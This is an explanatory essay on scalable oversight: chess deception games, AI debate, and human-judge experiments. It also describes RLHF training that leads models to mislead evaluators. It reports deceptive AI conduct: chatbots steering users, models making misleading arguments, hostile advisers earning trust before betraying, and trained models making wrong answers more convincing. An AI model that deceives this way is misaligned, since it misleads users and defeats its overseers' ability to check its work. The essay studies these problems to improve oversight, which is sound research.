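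Fear of losing customers restrains a company only if users eventually discover that its assistant misled them, and few people in the bookshop experiment noticed that the chatbot was steering them. A company can also replace the model behind an assistant, so users' past experience may be with a different adviser. Jones and colleagues had to switch models when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people much less than its predecessor did, but when it argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations, up from 66 percent.

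## What happened when chess players took advice from secret opponents?

In 2023, volunteers ran a small online experiment in which one adviser built up a chess player's trust in order to betray it. Three years earlier, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) had proposed using chess to practice dealing with an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages.

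In chess, experimenters can make the gap in skill between adviser and player as large as they like. Computers have outplayed the best humans since Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then the strongest program and far better than any person. A game also ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so no expert has to judge the advice, and a player who follows bad advice loses only a game. Miller and colleagues saw more danger in other subjects. For example, an AI adviser rewarded for getting people to design bridges with hidden flaws would produce plans that could mislead a real engineer.

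### An adviser that may want the player to lose

In the main design, a player receives advice from one AI system throughout a game. The system is randomly assigned either to help her win or to make her lose. She knows the odds but not which assignment it received. At those odds, she would do better to ignore every suggestion than to follow every one.

Suppose she wins half her games alone, 90 percent if she always obeys a friendly adviser and 10 percent if she always obeys a hostile one. If 40 percent of advisers are friendly, constant obedience would win her

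0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

of her games, or 42 percent. She can beat her own 50 percent only by telling good suggestions from bad ones, so nobody could mistake a mere acceptance shift for an improvement. Miller and colleagues also wanted to find out how unlikely a friendly adviser must be before a player should stop listening altogether. An answer of 40 percent would worry them more than an answer of 20 percent.

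The player would choose a move before reading the advice, then keep her move or switch to a suggested one, which would show whether the advice had any influence. She would also rate her chances as the game went on, because a player in a nearly hopeless position may follow advice she distrusts.

An AI player would act as the judge at first so that the advisers could train over millions of games, and people would replace it later. A hostile adviser would need to understand both chess and people. Obviously bad suggestions would expose it, so it would have to recommend moves that look good to a human but turn out badly a few moves later.

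A friendly adviser would also have trouble being believed, because the best move sometimes looks strange or even weak to people, and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. The friendly adviser therefore has to be right and also look trustworthy, ideally by giving advice that a hostile one would never give.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a player who must open two of many doors. One door hides a great prize (say $100), another a small prize (say $10), and the rest nothing. The adviser knows where the prizes are and suggests a door before each choice. A hostile adviser would never lead the player to the $100 just to keep her from the $10 afterwards, so if the first suggestion leads to the $100, she can trust the second.

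Now suppose that one door hides a trap that costs her $1,000 if she opens it second. A hostile adviser would give up $100 to get her to open that door. Good advice on the first choice then doesn't show whether the adviser is friendly, and a friendly adviser has no way to distinguish itself from a hostile one. The enemy in Sobel's model waits to deceive for the same reason.

### A game that the player won

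In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) tried a version with human advisers. Three of them advised a weak player against a stronger opponent. One wanted the player to win and the other two wanted him to lose. Ideally, the opponent would beat the player every time and lose to the advisers every time.

Zane did not let the advisers consult chess programs, because they had to give their own reasons (or invented ones) and would not have known a program's reasons. Zane also did not let two advisers play out their rival suggestions to the end. The game was meant to resemble people asking AI systems how to make more powerful AI safe, when nobody can test a plan first to see whether it ends in disaster.

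In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the dishonest ones. Zane very roughly estimated that the player, Alex, was at 800 to 900 points on the American rating scale, the advisers at up to 1500 or 1600, and the opponent, a computer program, at 1200 to 1300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point for every ten the opponent scores. On those estimates, Alex alone could expect about 9 percent of the points against the computer, and a player rated 1550 could expect about 85 percent.

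The dishonest advisers began with good suggestions to avoid exposing themselves. Alex's first big mistake came on move 17, when Adam recommended pushing a pawn. Zane, the honest adviser, had overlooked the computer's best reply and so raised little objection.

Four moves later, Zane wanted Alex to move his queen to the middle of the board. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, and tried to stop it by claiming that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help the computer. Alex believed this and made a quieter queen move. When the players checked the game with a chess program afterwards, they found that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's made-up warning had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost him the game.

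Near the end, Zane recommended a sacrifice that seemed to lead to a simple winning position. It looked so suspicious that Alex refused it. Miller and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty for friendly advisers. By then the computer had made several poor moves of its own, and Alex still won easily.

After Adam confessed, Alex had to say which of the other two advisers was honest, and he put 70 percent on Aphyer. Aphyer's comments in *Deception Chess* explain that the plan had been to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later", but the computer's position collapsed before Aphyer could do much damage. Miller and colleagues had warned that a hostile adviser who gives good advice to win trust may leave the player in too strong a position to need any more.

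Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move. This was sensible because one adviser was certain to be honest, so any unanimous recommendation had the honest adviser's support. Someone who consults three AI systems has no guarantee that any of them is honest. Alex also felt that he was playing better than usual, because the advisers suggested moves that he could recognise as good but would not have thought of himself.

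### A game that the player lost

The second player, Max, was new to chess. His three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent was a computer program with an official rating of 1400, which Zane thought was too high. Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the dishonest ones.

Max did not know chess notation well, and at least once he moved a different pawn from the one his advisers had suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly urged him to exchange queens, but Max took Blake and Henri's advice and moved a knight instead. On move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook in the corner, while Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max took the rook at once because he was afraid of running out of time. The computer then took his queen and checkmated him 12 moves later.

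This trap was shallower than the one Miller and colleagues had imagined, in which the damage shows only after several moves. Max's queen was already under attack, and a beginner with a minute to look could have checked whether it would still be under attack after the capture. Max also had more time than he feared, since the group used only a little over two of its three hours.

Afterwards, Max said he was sure that Blake was lying, although he may have become sure only after losing his queen. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. When Zane told him there were two, he correctly named Henri as the second, with 90 percent confidence. Max had lost his game, though, while Alex had won despite trusting a liar more than the honest adviser.

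### What the players and their readers disagreed about

Alex concluded that judging a suggested move had been much easier for him than finding a good one, but he doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill. Max's game somewhat supports that doubt. The advisers could not discuss more than one or two moves ahead with him, so they argued from general strategic ideas, and Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. A reader of the game saw this as a basic weakness of debate between AI systems, because either side can appeal to a general principle when the right move depends on details that the judge cannot follow.

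Readers also argued about Max's trouble with notation. Zane thought this and the short playing time were flaws that made the result harder to interpret. One critic replied that people taking advice from a far more capable AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate such mistakes. If Max's honest adviser had wanted to stop and explain notation but feared that nobody would believe him, that would have been worth knowing. (Conor and Zane did explain some of it during the game.) Others objected that a player who keeps misreading notation would lose even with three honest advisers. One compared the game to asking a grandmother who has never programmed to write difficult software with an AI's help. The first critic answered that people today may understand how to make very powerful AI safe about as well as she understands programming.

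Both sides have a point, and another experiment could settle the part of the dispute about chess. It would compare how often beginners lose with three honest advisers and how often beginners like Max lose when two of their three advisers are lying. Similar loss rates would mean that confusion causes the harm, while a much lower rate with honest advisers would mean that deception does.

Zane called the first result hopeful but expected dishonest AI systems to have many more chances to deceive, and noted that one success might be enough. Zane also wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious. A reader suggested that the adviser tell the player which move is best, admit that it looks like a trap, and offer a safer alternative. Adam, a dishonest adviser, kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad, because an honest adviser would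 not let people he knew were mostly liars talk him out of it.

### Arguments about single positions

Willis (2023) followed up with a quicker exercise in *AI debate*. He wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, who recommended different moves in the same position. Readers had to decide which move to play.

In one position, several readers preferred the deceptive adviser's move, including one rated 2100. This is weak evidence about deception because the two moves were close in strength. The reasoning of a weaker player, rated around 1450, is more informative. This player at first agreed with the truthful adviser but could not follow its longest line of moves, suspected a trick in it, and switched sides. The extra detail made the truthful adviser seem less trustworthy because the player could not check it. Some readers of Zane's first game had expected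 detail to favour honest advisers, since invented details are easier to contradict.

The same player then questioned both advisers about another position, which had a much clearer answer. The truthful adviser's move left White ahead by the equivalent of about two pawns, and the deceptive adviser's move left White behind by about as much. After a long exchange, the player chose the deceptive adviser's move with 75 percent confidence. Almost all the questions had been about one reply by Black, but the chosen move failed against a different reply. The deceptive adviser had dismissed that reply at the start, and the player never asked the truthful adviser about it. Even after seeing the computer's analysis, the player could not understand why Black was winning.

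Willis remarked that his readers differed widely in what they found suspicious. One reader, rated about 1400, leaned towards the truthful adviser in both positions because the deceptive advisers had proposed drastic moves without discussing the opponent's obvious replies. Another picked the right move in the first position largely because it looked less natural, like a computer's move.

A deceiver can also leave the best move unmentioned. Chris Land, a chess master who teaches, sometimes shows students three moves and asks which is best. They compare the three carefully and overlook a fourth that wins immediately. A dishonest adviser could recommend a weak move and compare it only with weaker ones, as the bookshop chatbots drew attention away from rival books. Land also thinks almost any human advice looks deceptive when the opponent is strong, because even an honest adviser's moves will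 often turn out badly.

People can judge much stronger chess advisers well when none of the advisers is hostile. According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an essay on combining advice from several programs, people choosing between programs' suggestions have beaten those same programs playing alone, even when the people were far below master strength. Those programs were all designed to win, so choosing the wrong suggestion usually did little harm, whereas a player who picks the wrong one of Zane's advisers may get the worst move that looks plausible.

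### A test that would show more

One win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The two games also differed in the player's skill, the advisers, the opponent and the player's grasp of the rules, so we cannot attribute the different results to any one of these. And because the advisers always gave reasons, we cannot tell whether the reasons helped Alex and Max or they would have done as well with only the suggested moves.

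A better test could use single positions, each with one clearly good move and one tempting bad one. A chess program would choose both moves, which would avoid the clue that Willis's reader noticed. Players would first pick a move alone, as Miller and colleagues proposed, and what they saw next would be assigned at random.

| What players see | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| No advice, only more time | Measures how much players improve by thinking longer |
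| Good moves with explanations | Shows how many errors come from confusion and not from deception |
| One suggested move, good half the time | Measures how well players sort moves without reasons |
| The same move with an explanation arguing for it | Shows whether reasons improve discrimination or only raise acceptance |

The experimenter would need about 390 bad suggestions in each of the last two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that explanations raise the acceptance of bad moves from 40 to 50 percent. With as many good suggestions and ten minutes per position, that comes to about 130 hours of play per group. Both numbers would be somewhat higher in practice because decisions by the same player tend to resemble each other. Detecting an equally large difference in how often players win would take about 390 full games per group, or nearly 1,000 hours at the pace of Alex's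 game.

If programs chose the moves, the explanations would come afterwards, which Zane wanted to avoid. That matters less for this test, because a player can check a reason against the board regardless of who thought of it. The experimenter could widen the capability gap by recruiting weaker players or by choosing bad moves whose flaws take longer to show.

Testing players on separate positions would not reproduce Aphyer's strategy of earning trust first. To reproduce it, the same adviser could help a player with 20 positions and give bad advice only on the most important ones. If only some players were told how each earlier suggestion had turned out, comparing the two groups would show whether feedback protects players or makes them easier to mislead once the adviser has a good record, as it did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

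Zane organised only two games. A later comment on the first game proposed giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of different strengths. That would make thousands of games feasible, but the judges would also be models, which would not panic about the clock as Max did.

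## Does hearing an opposing adviser help the judge find the truth?

Max lost his chess game even though one of his advisers kept telling him which suggestions were bad. But that adviser was arguing against two liars, and Max was a beginner who felt short of time. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that under better conditions an opponent could help a judge settle questions far beyond her own ability. In their proposal, two equally capable AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and each system tries only to win. They proposed debate mainly for training AI systems, but their argument also applies to a judge who just wants an answer.

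A judge who spot-checks a long argument will usually miss a single false step. An opposing adviser who knows where it is can point to it, and the judge then needs to check only that step.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest adviser says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a thousand. She asks the adviser how many primes there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so the adviser has to misstate at least one of them to reach 169. Suppose it says 95 and 74. The opponent points out that the count for the upper half is wrong, and the adviser must split that half in two and give a count for each part, at least one of which will again be wrong. After at most ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests herself. For primes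 up to a million, it would take about 20 rounds. An adviser who answered 168 could give true counts every time, so the opponent would have no wrong count to point out.

Most questions don't divide so neatly, but an opponent can still help. In another example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One adviser says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would have wrongly ruled out Bali. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind, even if she feels sure earlier.

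Debate also helps with claims that one adviser cannot prove alone. In the maze with three exits, a path to one exit did not show that the others were farther away. In a debate, an opponent who knew of a closer exit would show the path to it, so the lack of such a path would be evidence that none exists. In symbols, let *H* be the judge's check, *q* the question, *x* the adviser's answer and *y* an objection. The adviser needs an answer for which

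*H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible *y*,

where 1 means that the judge accepts it. Further rounds of objection and reply extend the range of questions. With perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, debate can in theory settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an impossibly long time.

The case for an opposing adviser depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues say experiments must show where this is true. In their small test, two competing programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program that had to identify it. The two programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. With six pixels revealed, the competition raised the third program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

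### When neither side can find the flaw

The original scheme assumed that an honest adviser could carry out a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest adviser needs far fewer steps, even if a dishonest opponent can use exponentially many.

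An honest adviser may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a dishonest adviser claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. It splits the possible divisors into ranges and says that no range contains an actual divisor. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its divisors, so the honest adviser can be certain that the claim is false and still have no idea which range to point to. If it guesses, it will almost certainly pick a range where the dishonest adviser is right, and a judge who doesn't understand the test will think the honest adviser has lost.

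A dishonest adviser only needs an argument with so many plausible steps that nobody can find the flawed one. The adviser doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

The same three researchers proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One adviser, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't tell which estimates it could successfully attack. Under certain assumptions, an honest adviser can win this game without using much more computation than its opponent.

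The main assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Suppose a claim depends on all 100 steps of an argument, and the estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound. If every step is in fact certain, an error of one percentage point per step has made a sound argument look doubtful. The guarantee therefore covers a true claim only if it has a sturdier argument, for example one with several independent lines of evidence. The judge must also be able to settle the smallest claims correctly, and real judges sometimes can't.

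### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Reading both arguments did not help people who had not read the full text choose the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, and people did about equally well with and without the arguments.

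The next attempt used skilled debaters and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as advisers and judges. The advisers had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their statements and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Without any advice, she would have been guessing. Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of debates, compared with 74 percent of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time (P = 0.04).

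The opponent was useful mainly because it revealed what the other side left out. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debates also averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. In 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In a third of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so neither debater could respond to her final reasoning.

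Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the adviser and found no difference between debate (78 percent) and consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued alone for the right one. Dishonest human advisers, by contrast, fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. An opponent can add little when the judge can already tell that the adviser is wrong. The researchers also introduced human consultancy months after the human debates began, with partly different participants, which weakens the comparison between the two.

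With stronger AI advisers, hearing a debate helped people more than hearing a single consultant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and certified quotations, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. For each statement, the software generated 16 drafts and chose the most persuasive. People were right 60 percent of the time without an adviser, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate.

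In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This fits the earlier point that a single adviser who convinces the judge of nearly everything can have only a small truth advantage. In a debate one side always loses, so equally skilled advisers persuade the judge half the time on average, however skilled they are. Extra skill can then help the side defending the right answer more than the other side, if the truth gives that side better material. The human judges' 88 percent accuracy means that advisers defending right answers won 88 percent of the debates and those defending wrong answers won 12 percent, a truth advantage of 76 percentage points.

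The stories were a favourable test because the advisers could prove what they said by quoting a text the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, only some of which came with a hidden text. The advisers were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When there was a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone, though all of them did best when they could read the text themselves.

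Debate had mixed results on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the advisers had no text hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate may help only when the judge knows less than the debaters but enough to follow their arguments.

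### Questions people already have opinions about

Judges of science-fiction stories start with no opinion, whereas many people had firm views on COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each participant gave an answer, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser (a consultancy) or two opposing ones (a debate), and answered again. The advisers cited sources. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

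| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points overall, and by about the same amount among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. In the mainstream group, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, because hearing a single adviser made their answers worse. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancies and 9 percent of debates. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

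*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject, for example that such aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also accept more specific false claims, such as that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read advice from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side made three statements of up to 100 words.

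The five experiments produced 507 human judgments. In the basic debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (P = 0.028). With a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. When asked about a related statement that the debate had not covered, judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

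The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below 50 percent, so its accuracy would have risen even if its members had switched to guessing. The consultancy group started at about 50 percent. After hearing the advice, the two groups were 9 points apart, and with fewer than 100 people in each, the gap could be due to chance. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent and from 50 to 54 percent. Combining all three debate groups, using group sizes inferred from the published percentages, gives a rise from 48 to 59 percent, which is a better guide to the size of the effect.

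A judge who is right 59 percent of the time is still wrong on about two questions in five, but her confidence gives some indication of which ones. Across two of the debate groups, judges were right on 61 percent of all answers and on 74 percent of those they gave with at least 75 percent confidence. A judge who could postpone a decision or ask someone else would do better to rely on a debate only when it leaves her fairly sure.

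### Juries and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also reused the answers from their debate and discussion experiments to test whether several judges do better than one. When they combined people's separate answers into majority votes, the votes were right 43 percent of the time before the debates and 63 percent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the second figure to 65 percent.

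Discussing a debate did not make people's judgments more accurate. Accuracy was 63 percent after people read the debate and 62 percent after they also discussed it with each other. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54 to 57 percent, which could be due to chance.

A majority vote amplifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 43 percent of the time. A vote can therefore add to what the judges have learned from a debate, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely if most of them still believe something false.

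AI models gained less from debate than people did. When not told to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this could be due to chance, and three other large models showed no clear change. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, dropped from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so debate gave them little new information. This would also explain why AI judges gained more in the experiments with hidden stories.

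The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief, and then let them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent, and judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The instructions for these mixed panels also gave the judges varied personalities, so we cannot tell which kind of variety helped. Panels of seven judges were not reliably better than panels of three.

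The models in these results were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model may have kept a false belief because it gave the first instruction more weight.

### Rhetoric on one side

Judges may respond to how each side presents its case, even though debate is supposed to reward the side with the better case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI adviser accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. People who had not read the story decided who was guilty.

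In most of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions introduced a point early so that it would dominate what followed, and others added logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. The manipulated side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit correctly.

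The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically reliable alone. The overall effect is slightly larger than the improvement from debate in the COVID-19 experiment. On similar questions, a dishonest adviser that used such techniques against a plain-spoken opponent might cancel most of the benefit of debate.

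Two features of the experiment make the effect look larger than it might be in a real debate. The researchers kept a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, whereas a live opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or explained a technical term. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48 percent compared with 63), which suggests that pointing out the tricks might help. But the people who noticed them may have been better judges to begin with.

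Judges named the culprit 63 percent of the time when the adviser accusing him spoke first, and 41 percent when that adviser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order never varied within a story, and the adviser accusing the culprit spoke first in only two of the four stories. Those two may just have been easier. Overall, judges were right only about half the time. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the debates helped.

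What judges paid attention to may matter more than the order. Among participants who explained their decision, 77 percent of those who focused on physical evidence were right, compared with 46 percent of those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This is again only a correlation, but physical evidence is probably the hardest part of a detective story to explain away.

### Compared with what?

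Debate beat consultancy in nearly all of these experiments, but consultancy is easy to beat. Michael and colleagues had their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case, in which an AI system has learned to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a consultant is probably a weak baseline. Left to choose, their AI adviser would have picked the right answer on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden text and 84 percent of the other text questions.

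The COVID-19 experiment shows how much this matters, because Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants. If we combine their figures, people answered correctly 84 percent of the time after talking to a consultant who was right, and 37 percent after talking to one who was wrong. If those rates held, a consultant who was right more often would have produced the following accuracies.

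| Share of questions on which the AI is right | Consultancy | Debate | Always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

The figure for debate stays the same because one adviser always argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, whichever the AI would have preferred. Debate's lead over consultancy disappears once the AI is right about 70 percent of the time. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, people would do better with a consultant than with a debate, and better still by accepting every answer it gives.

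Debate still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which consultancy did not. Before consultancy, participants agreed with 62 percent of the right positions and 39 percent of the wrong ones. Afterwards they agreed with 84 and 63 percent, so the gap shrank slightly, from 23 points to 21. The consultant had caused an acceptance shift, making people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In the debates, people chose right answers over wrong ones by 26 points beforehand and by 40 points afterwards. That improvement doesn't depend on how often the AI is right, but it was too small to make debate better than deferring to a reliable adviser.

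In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who judged debates about stories were right 88 percent of the time, so they would have done better than by deferring to any adviser that was right less often than that. But their advisers could quote from a text that settled the question. None of the experiments with human judges had a group that saw only the AI's preferred answer, so we don't know how a debate compares with the recommendation alone on the same questions.

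Comparing debate with consultancy is also a poor way to test whether rebuttals matter. When a consultant argues for the wrong answer, the judge hears nobody defend the right one, whereas in a debate she always hears it defended, even if neither side says anything useful about the other's case. A fairer comparison would show her an argument for each answer without rebuttals, which is what one of the groups checking facts with ChatGPT saw. Kenton and colleagues came close to this when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. The change made no significant difference to the AI judges, which suggests that they gained from hearing both cases and not from the rebuttals. Human judges may be different, since several in the New York experiment went wrong by stopping after the first round.

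A judge can compare debate with deference only if she knows roughly how often the AI is right. If she suspects a hidden incentive, she doesn't know which row of the table applies to her, and a method that is right 70 percent of the time in every row may be safer than one whose accuracy ranges from 50 to 90 percent. This reasoning assumes that one of the two advisers is defending the right answer. The experimenters ensured this by choosing two options and assigning one to each adviser, but on an open question, such as what is causing a patient's symptoms, both advisers may be wrong.

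## What happens when advisers are trained on the judge's approval?

Christiano's early proposal would have rewarded AI systems for giving explanations that people found compelling. Developers now do something close to this when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The AI advisers in the debates with human judges had no training on the verdicts. An adviser that learns from thousands of verdicts may become more accurate, or just better at winning approval.

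### Why approval can rise without correctness

RLHF begins with people rating a model's answers, or saying which of two answers they prefer. The developer then trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive. Next, the developer has the original model answer many questions, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

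Nobody needs to know the right answer for any of this. Correctness affects the reward only to the extent that the people who gave the ratings could recognise it. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, and the judge approves right answers at rate *H* and wrong ones at rate *F*, the share she approves is

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

If the adviser gets one more question in 100 right, the judge approves *H* − *F* more answers on average, where *H* is the share of right answers she approves and *F* is the share of wrong ones. That difference is her discrimination, so her approval rewards correctness only as much as she can tell right answers from wrong ones. If she approves both equally often, her approval gives the adviser no incentive to be right.

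Suppose the adviser is right half the time, and the judge approves 80 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, so she approves 65 answers in 100. If the adviser learns to get ten more questions in 100 right, she approves 68. If it instead learns nothing about the subject but makes its wrong answers convincing enough for her to approve 60 percent of them, she approves 70. The gap between her approval rates for right and wrong answers then shrinks from 30 points to 20, so getting ten more questions right would add only two approvals instead of three. Whether the adviser learns to be right more often or to be more convincing when wrong depends partly on which is easier to learn.

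### An early experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. One small language model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve problems it was given.

Automatic stand-ins for people gave the rewards during training, and people judged only the finished models. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about similar passages and the other on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots online. In a pilot study, students had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these tests predicted the students'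 verdicts (*r* = 0.59) better than real correctness did (*r* = 0.49).

The judges were 35 freelancers and ten students. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes to assess each answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly affected the judges.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
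|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges seemed to try just as hard after the model was trained. The freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer about a passage. Judges could notice this, as people checking facts with ChatGPT had. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs written after training were also harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

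When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and the judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem.

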